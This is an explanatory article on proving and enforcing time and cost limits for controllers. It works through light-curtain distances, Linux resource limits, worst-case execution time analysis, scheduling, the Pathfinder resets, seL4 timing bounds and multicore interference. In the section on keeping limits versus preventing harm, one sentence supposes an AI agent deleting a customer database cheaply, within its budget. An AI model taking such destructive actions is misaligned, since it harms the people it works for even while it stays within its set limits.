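# Hard-coded time and cost limits on controllers: what can be proved and where the proofs stop holding

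## What is a hard limit on a controller, and what is it meant to prevent?

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and decides what happens next. Thermostats, autopilots, factory presses and the software agents that now act on company computers all contain controllers. Engineers can make a controller safer by setting limits, which are numbers fixed in advance that it must not exceed, such as how long it may take to respond, how much it may spend or how much force it may apply. A limit is hard-coded if it is in code or configuration that the controller cannot change while it runs. Sometimes engineers can also prove that, under stated assumptions, no run will exceed a given number, which is then called a bound.

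Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a house, an engine or an aircraft. Sensors measure the plant and actuators act on it. As the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* describes it, the controller processes the sensor signals and drives the actuators, following a rule called the control law. A thermostat does this to hold a room near a chosen temperature while people open doors and the weather changes. Each command affects later sensor readings, which creates a feedback loop. Feedback can steady a system, but FBSwiki's *Introduction* warns that it can also cause instability when engineers use it badly. Delay is a common cause. James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788 combined sensing, control and actuation in one spinning mechanism, but a program needs time to compute, and the plant keeps changing during that time.

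### A blade behind a light curtain

Some cutting machines have a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, a safety controller signals the brake to stop the blade. The curtain is the sensor, the brake is the actuator and the moving blade is the plant. Because the curtain doesn't physically block the hand, it must be far enough from the blade that the blade has stopped by the time the hand reaches it.

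The international standard for that distance is ISO 13855. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the one of 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the distance from the curtain to the hazard. K is the speed of approach, 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms. T is the overall response time, from the moment the curtain trips until the machine is safe. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) is the distance a hand can move through the curtain before it trips, and Z is a further allowance for things like measurement error or a weakening brake.

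Suppose that T is 0.20 seconds and the designer sets Z to zero. K × T is then 400 mm, so the curtain stands 400 mm plus D from the blade. The hand travels D before the curtain trips, then covers the remaining 400 mm in the 0.20 seconds the blade needs to stop. Now suppose that stopping really takes 0.26 seconds. The hand can travel 520 mm in that time, so it reaches the blade 0.06 seconds before the blade stops. D doesn't help, because the hand has already covered that distance when the curtain trips. To prevent contact, the designer would have had to set Z to at least 120 mm.

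The safety claim therefore depends on the timing claim, which has several parts. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, from the US workplace safety regulator, lists the stopping time of the machine, the response times of the control system and of the sensing device, and an allowance for variation in the brake. According to Pilz, a manufacturer may calculate T from its components or measure it by taking the highest of ten readings, but a later stop could be slower than all ten. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) makes the same objection to timing software by test, because the longest run observed is generally shorter than the longest run possible. Brakes also wear, and OSHA notes that periodic checks with a stop-time meter can show whether the distance is still right for the machine.

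The approach speed, K, is also an assumption. The US rule for presses uses a hand speed of 63 inches per second, or about 1,600 mm/s. For the same 0.20 seconds, its basic formula requires a little over 320 mm, while the ISO formula starts from 400 mm. ISO also allows 1,600 mm/s once the calculated distance exceeds 500 mm, provided the result stays at 500 mm or more. ISO describes its speeds as proven in practical experience, but they don't cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

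### Time, cost and size of action

The curtain depends on a time limit. Engineers also limit cost, which covers whatever the controller uses up, such as processor seconds, memory, network calls or money. And they limit the size of the action, such as the speed of a robot arm, the dose from a pump or the load on a wing. A controller can keep within one kind of limit and break another, since a command that arrives on time and stays within its cost limit may still be far too large. The evidence for a time limit depends on the hardware, the evidence for a cost limit depends on correct counting, and the evidence for an action limit depends on how the actuators and the plant respond.

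Limits also differ in who can override them. Linux has two kinds, which Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* calls soft and hard. When a program reaches its soft limit on processor time, the kernel (the core of the operating system) sends it a signal. By default the signal ends the program, but the program can catch it and keep running. The kernel then repeats the signal every second, raising the soft limit by one second each time, until the program reaches the hard limit and the kernel kills it. An ordinary program can lower its hard limit but cannot raise it again. A program with administrator privileges can raise or lower either limit.

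So a limit is hard only for a program that lacks the privilege to change it. In this sense, a controller that runs with administrator rights has no hard limits.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to override the limits. Airbus (2023) traces its flight envelope protection largely to the A320 of 1988, whose computers process inputs from the pilot or autopilot before sending commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, the pilot cannot exceed the protected limits on pitch, bank and load. According to Airways magazine, Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft give warnings and "soft stops" that the pilot can push through in an emergency.

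### Why no procedure can bound every program

An engineer who has to guarantee a response time cannot rely on a general tool for the job, because no tool can return an upper bound on running time for every program. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

No tool can compute the worst-case running time of every program, because such a tool would also tell us whether any given program finishes. As TU Dortmund puts the argument, one would only have to look whether the computed time was less than infinity. But no checker can correctly report whether every program finishes. If such a checker H existed, we could write a program G that runs H on G's own text, then loops forever if H reports "finishes" and stops at once if H reports "never finishes". H would be wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

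This rules out a single tool that works for all programs, but proofs for particular programs are still possible, and many are easy. A loop that counts to ten, for example, stops after ten rounds. The finite memory of real computers does not help much. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat a state, so in principle one could run it and see which happens, but a million bits of memory have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. Most controllers are supposed to run forever, so the bound has to apply to each pass around the control loop, from reading the sensors to issuing a command.

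One way around the problem is to restrict how programs are written. Wilhelm and colleagues describe real-time software as using a limited style in which every loop has a maximum number of iterations and recursion (a routine calling itself) is either forbidden or limited in depth. An analysis can then cover all possible executions and bound the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the code can take on given hardware when nothing interrupts it. The bound is usually higher than the true worst case because the analysis has to simplify.

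Restricting how a program can be written can make it possible to bound its running time, but the bound may be too large to be useful. For example, a program might consist of fifty-one short routines, each of which calls the next one twice, except for the last, which performs a single step. The program has no loops or recursion, so it is certain to finish, but it performs that last step 2<sup>50</sup> times, which takes about thirteen days at a billion steps per second.

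The alternative is to let any program run without analysing it beforehand, and stop it if it exceeds a limit. The Linux limit on processor time works this way. So does Ethereum, a blockchain whose network runs programs written by strangers. The sender of each transaction declares a maximum number of computational steps, and if the program exceeds it, the network undoes the program's changes and keeps the fee.

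The cut-off cannot guarantee that the controller finishes its work. That may be tolerable for a payment, which the network can undo. But if the cut-off stops the press controller just before it signals the brake, the blade keeps moving even though the controller stayed within its time limit. A controller for a physical plant therefore needs either a proof that it always finishes in time or a safe fallback for when it doesn't.

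### If the assumptions hold

Every guarantee in this subject has the same form. Write c(t) for the quantity under the limit (time elapsed, money spent, force applied) and L for the limit:

if assumptions A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub> hold, then in every run and at every moment, c(t) ≤ L.

The proof for the light curtain assumes that the hand moves no faster than K, that it penetrates no further than D before the curtain trips, and that the machine stops within T. It follows that the hand never meets a moving blade. If the stop takes 0.26 seconds, longer than T, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about control systems generally, that a guarantee engineers derive from a model is invalid for a real system that departs significantly from it. One remedy is to build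 the uncertainty into the model. If the designer assumes only that the machine stops within 0.26 seconds, the assumption is more likely to be true, but the curtain must be 120 mm further back.

Engineers can establish a guarantee before the program runs or enforce it during the run. A *static proof* covers every run the model allows, as with a restricted program in which every path has a known maximum length. *Run-time enforcement* puts a mechanism between the controller and the plant that passes acceptable commands through and stops or replaces the others. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this works whatever the main controller is, including a neural network or a human. Enforcement still needs a static proof that the mechanism, which is also a program, is correct and fast enough, but the mechanism is usually much smaller than the controller it guards.

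Many of these proofs rest on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it always holds. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. "Has not hit the wall" is true of this car but is not an invariant, because nothing the driver does now can keep it true. A suitable invariant is "can still stop before the wall", which the driver can preserve by braking in time. At a hard deceleration of 8 m/s², the car would have needed about 125 metres to stop.

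Braking here is the *fallback*, a simple action that takes over when the main controller can no longer be trusted. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

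The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a Linux resource limit, it includes the kernel and often the library that programs use to set the limit, and both have had faults. The Linux man-pages record that some older kernels treated a processor-time limit of zero as no limit at all. On 32-bit machines, an older version of the standard C library turned very large limits into "unlimited". Programmers later fixed or worked around both faults, but until then an administrator could set a limit, see no error, and have no limit in force.

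### Keeping the limit and preventing the harm

Whether the controller respects its limit is a separate question from whether respecting it prevents the harm. Engineers make a similar distinction between verification ("Did we build the system right?") and validation ("Did we build the right system?"), in the wording of Hobbs and colleagues. A proof that c(t) never exceeds L shows only that the limit holds. Showing that L is the right number, or that c is the right thing to measure, requires knowledge of the world outside the proof.

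A light curtain can meet its response time on every trial and still fail to protect someone who reaches over the top or is already standing between the beams and the blade. ISO requires designers to consider these ways around the safeguard, but does not cover the danger from material the machine throws out. Similarly, an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools in a loop) can delete a customer database for a few cents, well within its budget.

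A limit can even contribute to the harm. Aviation Today (1999) reported some airline pilots' argument against hard load limits. The 2.5 g limit protects the airframe, but a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead may need to pull harder and accept the damage. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, granted that excessive load can compromise an aircraft's structure, but said the structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". His point does not settle whether soft limits are safer overall, which depends on how often pilots need to exceed 2.5 g compared with how often they would do so by mistake. A proof that the computers always hold the aircraft to 2.5 g does not establish either frequency.

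## How is an upper limit on running time proved?

A light curtain's response time includes the time its software takes to detect a blocked beam and signal the brake. To prove a limit on that time, engineers first bound the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each piece of code. They then add the longest time the code can spend waiting for other code.

### Bounding a small loop

Suppose the curtain has eight beams and the controller keeps the latest reading from each one in memory. This routine checks them:

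```
count = 0
for i = 0 to 7
    if beam[i] is blocked
        confirm it and add 1 to count
    else
        note that it is clear
if count = 0
    run a self-test
else
    signal the brake
```

The table gives invented costs for a simple processor, in clock cycles.

| Block | What it does | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | sets the counters to zero | 5 |
| Test | checks whether any beams remain | 4 |
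| Read | fetches and checks one reading | 6 or 26 |
| Blocked | confirms and counts a blocked beam | 30 |
| Clear | notes a clear beam | 10 |
| Decide | checks the count | 4 |
| Self-test | tests the equipment | 150 |
| Brake | signals the brake | 40 |

The analysis starts from the binary, the machine code that the processor executes, because compilers rearrange programs and the source code lacks the memory addresses that affect timing. A tool divides the binary into blocks like these and records which block can follow which in a *control-flow graph*. Here, Start leads to Test, and Test leads either to Read or, when no beams remain, to Decide. Some programs compute the address of their next instruction as they run, so their graphs must include every address they might reach.

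The next step is to bound the number of times the loop runs. At the start of each round, i equals the number of rounds already completed. This is an invariant because both numbers start at zero and increase by one each round. The loop ends when i reaches 8, so Read runs at most eight times and Test at most nine. Tools can find many bounds of this kind automatically. When they can't, a programmer has to supply the bound, and a mistake in it can make the final limit on running time too low.

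Suppose that every reading takes 26 cycles, every beam is blocked and the routine ends with the self-test. The total would be 5 + (9 × 4) + (8 × 26) + (8 × 30) + 4 + 150 = 643 cycles, but no run can follow this path because the self-test runs only when no beam is blocked. A tool can detect the contradiction by collecting the conditions along the path and checking whether they can all be true. Once such paths are excluded, the longest run has eight blocked beams, ends with the brake signal and takes 533 cycles.

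The calculated limit still allows too much time for the readings. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Here a reading takes 6 cycles if it is in the cache and 26 if the processor has to fetch it from main memory, so the time depends on what the program did earlier. *Abstract interpretation* deals with this by calculating with descriptions that each cover many possible machine states. For a cache, the description can be a list of the data certain to be there at a given point in the program. Where two paths meet, the tool keeps only the items on both lists.

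At the start of the routine, the list is empty. The processor copies memory into the cache in fixed-size pieces called lines, and we assume that all eight readings share a line. The first reading may take 26 cycles, but it brings the other seven into the cache. If nothing in the loop can remove that line from the cache, the remaining readings take 6 cycles each. The eight readings together take at most 26 + (7 × 6) = 68 cycles instead of 208, and the total falls from 533 to 393. Pipelines, which overlap the execution of successive instructions, require the same kind of analysis.

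On some processors, a tool that can't tell whether data will be in the cache can't safely assume that it won't be. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts which way a branch in the program will go and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong prediction fills part of the cache with useless instructions. If an earlier instruction is missing from the cache, the delay can prevent the wrong prediction, so the run with the cache miss finishes sooner. For processors with these *timing anomalies*, the analysis may have to follow both the hit and the miss.

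The last step is to find the costliest path. We could do this by hand here, but even eight beams can be blocked or clear in 256 combinations, and the number of paths in a real program is far too large to list. *Integer linear programming* avoids the list by counting how often each block runs. If block b costs at most t<sub>b</sub> cycles and runs x<sub>b</sub> times, a solver looks for the whole numbers x<sub>b</sub> that maximise

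Σ t<sub>b</sub> x<sub>b</sub>

under constraints that describe the program:

- x<sub>Start</sub> = 1
- x<sub>Test</sub> = x<sub>Start</sub> + x<sub>Blocked</sub> + x<sub>Clear</sub>
- x<sub>Test</sub> = x<sub>Read</sub> + x<sub>Decide</sub>
- x<sub>Read</sub> = x<sub>Blocked</sub> + x<sub>Clear</sub>
- x<sub>Decide</sub> = x<sub>Self-test</sub> + x<sub>Brake</sub>
- x<sub>Read</sub> ≤ 8
- x<sub>Blocked</sub> ≤ 8 × (1 − x<sub>Self-test</sub>)

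The equations require that the program leave each block as many times as it enters it. The two inequalities set the loop bound and rule out the impossible path. To account for the cache, we split Read into a first reading, which takes 26 cycles and happens at most once, and later readings, which take 6 cycles each. The maximum is 393 cycles, when all eight beams are blocked. The solver has to find the true maximum, because an answer even slightly below it would be too low to serve as a bound.

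### Why measurement gives only an estimate

An engineer could also run the routine and time it. With all beams clear it takes 343 cycles, including the self-test. With one beam blocked it takes 253, and each further blocked beam adds 20. A tester who blocks at most five beams by hand would never see more than 343 cycles and might conclude that the all-clear case is the slowest, but the real maximum is 393. If an earlier test has left the readings in the cache, every measurement is also 20 cycles too low.

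A tester could try all 256 combinations for this routine. But a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and its running time also depends on what is in the caches and the pipeline when it starts. On a processor with timing anomalies, the tester may be unable to identify the worst starting state to measure from. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore call the results of such tests estimates. For example, Blackham, Shi and colleagues point out in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011) that other researchers disproved the upper bounds that measurement had suggested for RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux.

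Measurement is still a useful check on a proof. A run that takes longer than the proved bound shows that the model is wrong somewhere. If every run is far below the bound, the analysis may be too pessimistic, or the tests may have missed the worst case.

### From one task to several

A WCET bound covers a task that has the processor to itself. Most controllers run several tasks on one processor, so the *response time* of a task, from the moment it is ready to run until it finishes, also includes waiting. In a common arrangement, each task has a fixed priority and the processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready, interrupting a less urgent one if necessary. The worst-case response time R of a task then satisfies

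R = C + B + Σ<sub>j</sub> ⌈R/T<sub>j</sub>⌉ C<sub>j</sub>

C is the task's own execution time. B is the longest time that less urgent tasks can block it, for example by holding something it needs. The sum covers every more urgent task j, which runs once in each period T<sub>j</sub> for at most C<sub>j</sub>. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈R/T<sub>j</sub>⌉ is the largest number of times task j can become ready while our task is unfinished.

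R appears on both sides because a longer wait gives the other tasks time to run again. We can solve the equation by starting with R = C, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new R. If R stops changing, it is the response time. If it passes the deadline, the task may be late.

Suppose a press controller has three tasks, each of which must finish before it is next due to start. The beam check is the most urgent, followed by motor control and then the display.

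| Task | Execution time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Beam check | 1 ms | 4 ms |
| Motor control | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Display | 3 ms | 12 ms |

With no blocking, the calculation for the display goes as follows:

| R tried | Beam checks | Motor-control runs | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
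| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The display task always finishes within 10 ms, inside its deadline of 12 ms. The equation covers every possible timing of the three tasks because it assumes the worst case for the display, in which all three become ready at the same moment. C. L. Liu and James Layland proved in 1973 that this is the worst case. They also gave a quicker test, which adds up the fraction of the processor's time that each task needs. Three tasks are certain to meet their deadlines if the total is at most about 78 per cent. Our tasks need 83 per cent, so we need the response-time equation to determine whether they meet theirs.

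Now suppose the beam check really takes 2 ms. The values for the display become 3, 7, 11 and then 13, which is past the deadline. We can confirm this by counting. In 12 ms, three beam checks take 6 ms and two runs of motor control take 4 ms, which leaves 2 ms for a display task that needs 3. The beam check and motor control still meet their deadlines. An error in the WCET of one task has made a different task late, although nobody changed its code.

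The original example leaves some room for blocking. If a fourth, less urgent task could hold up the others for 2 ms, the display would finish at exactly 12 ms and motor control at exactly 6 ms. With 3 ms of blocking, both could miss their deadlines.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

In July 1997, soon after landing on Mars, NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft began to reset its computer unexpectedly because a task could be blocked for a time with no useful upper limit.

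An urgent task that distributed data from the spacecraft's main data bus shared a lock with a low-priority task that collected weather data. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, so the bus task had to wait whenever the weather task held it. The wait should have been short, but medium-priority tasks that didn't use the lock could interrupt the weather task while it held the lock, and the bus task then had to wait for them too. Another part of the software reset the computer when it found that the bus task had not finished in time.

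This is called *priority inversion* because medium-priority work delays a more urgent task. If the weather task needs the lock for another 1 ms but medium-priority tasks occupy the processor for 80 ms, the bus task waits 81 ms. An engineer could not work out this figure from the weather task's code. In the response-time equation, B must include all the medium-priority work that could run before the weather task releases the lock.

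The engineers fixed the fault from Earth by turning on *priority inheritance* in the lock's settings. Under this rule, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. Medium-priority tasks can then no longer interrupt the task holding the lock, so in the example the bus task waits only 1 ms. For a single lock, B becomes the longest time that a less urgent task can hold the lock, and WCET analysis can bound that time.

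Under priority inheritance, a task that needs several locks may have to wait for a different holder for each one, and two tasks can still wait for each other forever. A stricter rule, the priority ceiling protocol, prevents both problems. It gives each lock the priority of the most urgent task that ever uses it and restricts which tasks can take further locks while that one is in use. A task then waits for at most one locked section of a less urgent task.

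### Bounding an operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel can also block an urgent task. If the kernel can't be interrupted, the task may have to wait while the kernel finishes a long operation for an unimportant program. The longest such operation therefore contributes to B for every task.

Researchers in Sydney spent several years finding an upper limit on running time for seL4, a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel* (Blackham, Shi and Heiser, 2012) reports that the kernel's formal proof had taken 25 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, which a computer checked. The proof showed that the C code does what its specification requires and that every call to the kernel eventually returns, but it didn't set a limit on how long a call could take.

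The kernel runs with interrupts switched off, which simplifies the proof because nothing else can change its data partway through an operation. During some long operations, it checks at *preemption points* whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, the kernel pauses the operation, handles the interrupt and resumes the operation later.

#### The first bounds

In the 2011 analysis, Blackham and colleagues modelled seL4 on an 800 MHz ARM processor. They worked out by hand the maximum number of iterations for each of its 56 loops. They treated every function call as a separate copy of the function so that they could analyse the cache separately for each call. This turned 2,384 blocks of code into about 400,000 and produced a problem with 2.3 million variables, which took about four hours to solve. The first limit they calculated was more than 20 ms, but it came from a path that could never occur,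 so they excluded impossible paths by hand until the slowest remaining path appeared feasible.

Their early results had already exposed a problem with how seL4 chose which thread (a strand of a running program) to run next. To save time on average, the kernel left blocked threads in the queue of threads ready to run, because most of them would probably be ready again soon. In the worst case, the kernel had to check many blocked threads before finding one that could run. The researchers changed the design so that the queue holds only threads that can run, and the kernel takes the first one. They also added preemption points to the code that creates and deletes objects, which are the kernel's records of things like threads and regions of memory.

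After these changes, the bound on interrupt latency was 1.74 ms. This is the longest time from when an interrupt arrives until the program that handles it starts. It holds even if untrusted programs can use every kernel operation. If the designer allows only message passing and a few other simple operations, the bound falls to 492.1 µs, made up of 387.4 µs for the longest operation and 104.7 µs to deliver the interrupt.

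These bounds were far above anything the researchers observed. When they recreated the worst paths on the real processor, the longest operation took 305.2 µs, compared with a bound of 1,634.8 µs. For other kinds of kernel entry, the bound was up to ten times the observed time. Part of the gap came from the cache, which replaces its contents at random, so the analysis could safely rely on only a quarter of its capacity. The tests can't show how much of the gap is pessimism in the analysis, because the researchers could not force the cache and pipeline into their worst states.

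#### A faster kernel and a lower bound

Blackham (2013), in *Towards Verified Microkernels for Real-Time Mixed-Criticality Systems*, reports that further changes lowered the bound for the longest operation on a 532 MHz processor from 3,851 µs to 332.4 µs, with additional preemption points accounting for most of the reduction. Adding the time to deliver the interrupt brought the total latency to 356 µs.

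Some of the improvement required new data structures. The kernel had kept a table of address spaces (the memory maps of running programs) in groups of 1,024. Finding a free place could mean searching a whole group, and deleting a group meant visiting every entry. Neither job was easy to interrupt. Blackham replaced the table with extra records next to the memory maps. The kernel could then delete an address space one entry at a time and pause after any entry. The records doubled the memory the maps needed.

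Blackham also kept frequently used code and data permanently in the cache, which cut the bound for delivering an interrupt from 36.2 µs to 19.5 µs. Switching on a larger second-level cache reduced the longest observed operation from 101.9 µs to 80.5 µs but raised the proved bound from 332.4 µs to 436.3 µs. The bound rose because a fetch from main memory took 96 cycles with that cache on, instead of 60, and the analysis couldn't prove that the cache would prevent enough of these fetches to make up for the extra time. An engineer who needs a low proved bound may therefore have to switch off hardware that makes the computer faster in practice.

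The formal proof of seL4 didn't yet cover the new preemption points. A preemption point can expose data in a half-finished state, but every kernel invariant has to hold there. Blackham and colleagues estimated that redoing the proof for their change to object creation alone would take nine person-months.

#### Carrying facts from the source to the binary

The earlier analyses also depended on loop bounds and impossible paths worked out by hand. In *Complete, High-Assurance Determination of Loop Bounds and Infeasible Paths for WCET Analysis* (2016), Sewell, Kam and Heiser replaced this work with proofs. They returned to the formally verified version of the kernel, which had fewer preemption points, and extended the analysis in 2017.

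Some loops are easy to bound from the binary. One example adds 4 to a number in each round and stops when the number equals 256. The tool proves that the number keeps rising, starts below 256 and is a multiple of 4, so the loop runs at most 64 times. The proof needs the multiple of 4 because a loop that started at 2 would go from 254 to 258 and miss 256.

Other bounds depend on facts that the binary doesn't contain. When a program refers to a kernel object by its 32-bit address, the kernel looks the address up in a series of tables, each handling some of the bits. If a table could handle zero bits, the lookup might never end. The existing proof of the C code establishes that every table handles at least one bit, so the lookup takes at most 32 rounds.

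To use this fact, the researchers had to connect the C code to the binary. They used *translation validation*, which checks the output of an ordinary compiler after compilation. One tool converts the C code into a simple graph language, and another converts the binary into the same language, each with a proof that the meaning is unchanged. A solver then compares the two versions function by function. For a loop, it looks for a relation between the rounds in C and the rounds in the binary and proves by induction that the relation always holds. A limit of 32 rounds in C then gives a limit on the rounds in the binary.

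Only the lookup loop needed its whole bound carried over in this way. More often the tool analysed the binary directly and used facts from the C code as assumptions. For example, if the C code adds 12 to a number and the existing proof shows that the addition never overflows, the tool can assume that the matching addition in the binary never overflows either.

*High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* (Sewell, Kam and Heiser, 2017) reports bounds for all 69 loops that needed one. Five more loops contained preemption points, which limited how long they could delay an interrupt. Using the binary alone, the tool found 48 of the 69 bounds. The researchers had to add 23 statements to the C code, but they proved each one, so a mistaken statement could not go unnoticed in the analysis. The tool then found the bounds automatically. After a patch changed more than 500 lines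 of the kernel, it still found all but one, which it missed because the researchers had forgotten a build setting.

The tool also ruled out impossible paths automatically. It took the slowest path the solver found, tested whether parts of it could occur together, excluded any combinations that could not, and solved the problem again. In 2016 this cut the bound for a restricted system from 375,000 cycles to 193,000, with almost all of the improvement in the first two rounds.

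The method depends on the C code following the rules of the language. On two standard test programs, the tool reported that loops ran zero times. Both programs had a main function that was supposed to return a number but didn't, which the tool's version of C forbids. The tool's analysis excludes any run that breaks the rules, so it treated the main function as never running. The existing proof for seL4 rules out such errors, but other software needs a separate check for them.

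#### The bounds in 2017

For version 3.1.0 of the verified kernel, the 2017 bound was 6,349,000 cycles, or about 12 ms at 532 MHz. This is much longer than Blackham's 332.4 µs because the verified kernel still lacked many of the added preemption points. Most of the 12 ms went into a single loop that clears memory. The bound assumes that three slow operations for cancelling messages already had preemption points, so it holds for the kernel as it stood only if the system forbids those operations.

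In a restricted configuration that forbids most complex operations, excluding impossible paths reduced the bound from 1,193,000 cycles to 532,000, or about 1 ms. In the general configuration, excluding them reduced the bound by only 8 per cent, because the path through the memory-clearing loop can actually occur.

Sewell and colleagues then made that loop interruptible. When the kernel created an object, it had to clear the memory the object would occupy, which could be as much as 16 MiB. To pause partway through, it needed a record of how much it had cleared, and there was no spare room to store one. But the kernel already recorded how much memory was available for new objects. The researchers required all available memory to be clear, so the same number could also be used to track how much had been cleared. The kernel now clears memory in small pieces before making it available, and checks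 for interrupts along the way.

The change added 62 lines of C and removed 56, but the proof required about 20,000 lines of changes and nine weeks of work by an experienced engineer. Afterwards, a system could create objects of any size while it ran, as long as it didn't delete them, with a bound of 525,000 cycles, about the same as for the restricted configuration. These results apply to the kernel and processors of that time, and Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes later work to redo the analysis for a newer kernel.

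### When the result is a theorem

A task is certain to meet its deadline if its calculated response time is no longer than the deadline and all of these conditions hold:

- The processor runs the exact binary that the engineers analysed. Compiling the same source code again with different settings can change its timing.
- The control-flow graph includes every path the binary can take, every loop bound is correct, and every path the engineers excluded is impossible.
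- The hardware model never gives a time shorter than the real one, whatever the state of the caches and pipeline at the start. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that chip makers seldom publish enough detail to confirm this, and that tests can reveal errors in a model but can't prove there are none.
- The hardware settings match the model, including any caches or branch prediction that the engineers switched off.
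- The solver finds the true maximum, or at least a number that is no lower.
- Each task becomes ready at most once per period and has to finish before it is next ready. The calculation also includes the time for interrupts and for switching between tasks.
- The processor always runs the most urgent ready task, except during the blocking that B covers, and no task pauses itself partway through its work.
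- B covers the longest possible wait for locks and for the kernel.
- Other processor cores don't slow the code down by competing for memory, or the model allows for the delay.
- Programs use only the kernel operations that the analysis covered. For the general seL4 bound, the software that sets up the system must also keep every object to 64 KiB or less. If it doesn't, the kernel still behaves correctly, but the time bound no longer applies.

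## When does a proved time limit stop being true?

Researchers have found that several conditions a proved time limit depends on can fail, and that some published methods for calculating response times were wrong.

### When the processor's timings are unknown

The seL4 bounds depended on knowing the longest time each instruction could take on a particular Arm processor. According to *WCET*, the project page of Sydney's Trustworthy Systems group, Arm stopped publishing these figures when it moved to out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions as they run. Without those figures, the group could not analyse newer Arm processors, so it archived the project.

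*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) says that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees" in about 2017, by which time the analysis tool no longer had a maintainer. The kernel later moved to 64-bit processors and gained a variant that gives programs budgets of processor time. The old bounds don't apply to current versions.

In July 2026 they reported a new analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, an open architecture with some publicly available processor designs. They started from Heptane, an open-source tool for analysing ordinary applications, and had to adapt it to kernel code. For example, a kernel call ends by switching back to the user's program, while Heptane was designed for programs that end by returning from their main function. At first the cache analysis never finished, because it moved on to later parts of the kernel before the results for earlier parts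 were settled. The researchers changed it to go through the control-flow graph in order and repeat only the loops, and it then finished in about an hour.

The analysis now covers the whole kernel, about 11,000 lines of C, but it can't yet give a bound. It uses placeholder timings of 3 cycles for any instruction that doesn't access memory and 1, 10 or 100 cycles for a memory access, depending on where the data is. It also assumes that every loop runs ten times. Under these assumptions, the slowest system call takes about 21 million cycles and the slowest interrupt about 470,000.

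These results could be too high, because the researchers haven't yet excluded impossible paths, or too low, because some loops may run more than ten times. One lookup loop in the earlier kernel could run 32 times. Sillitoe and colleagues call the 21 million cycles an order-of-magnitude estimate.

To replace the placeholder timings, the researchers are studying CVA6, an open RISC-V processor. They simulate each of its execution units with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, to try to prove that no input takes longer. If the proof fails, the checker produces a counterexample, and the researchers raise the limit or correct their assumptions about how the rest of the processor uses the unit. They expect to finish in early 2027.

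A few loops will still have no fixed bound because their length depends on the system's configuration or the number of waiting messages. The kernel will need more preemption points for these loops, or a bound that varies with the configuration. The analysis also covers only a single core that executes instructions in order.

### When other cores get in the way

Most modern processors have several cores, each running its own program. Even if the programs exchange no data, they can delay each other because the cores usually share a cache and main memory. One program's data can push another's out of the cache. Main memory is divided into banks, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. If two cores need different rows in the same bank, the memory has to keep closing one row and opening the other.

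Löfwenmark and Nadjm-Tehrani (2016), in *Understanding Shared Memory Bank Access Interference in Multi-Core Avionics*, measured the effect on four avionics programs. Each had its own core and its own quarter of the shared cache. The programs ran sixty times a second, so each run had to finish within 16,667 µs. The slowest program, Mult, gave these results:

| Programs on the other three cores | Longest run of Mult |
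|---|---|
| None | 16,615 µs |
| The other avionics programs | 16,620 µs |
| Programs that use memory heavily | 17,075 µs |
| The same, with a limit on memory requests | 16,654 µs |

The heavy memory use made Mult less than 3 per cent slower, but that was enough for it to miss its deadline by 408 µs. To enforce the limit in the last row, the operating system counted each program's memory requests and suspended any program that used up its allowance. Mult then finished 13 µs before its deadline.

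The researchers also calculated a worst case. Mult and the operating system make 21,900 memory requests in each run, and each could wait up to 0.209 µs for the other cores, giving a total of 16,615 + (21,900 × 0.209) ≈ 21,192 µs, far beyond the deadline. An engineer would have rejected Mult based on this calculation but accepted it after 1,800 successful runs with only the other avionics programs.

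Interference can be much greater than this. MASTECS (2021), a European project on multicore timing, ran object-detection software while one to seven other cores made heavy use of the shared cache. The lowest frame rate was almost ten times lower than without this contention.

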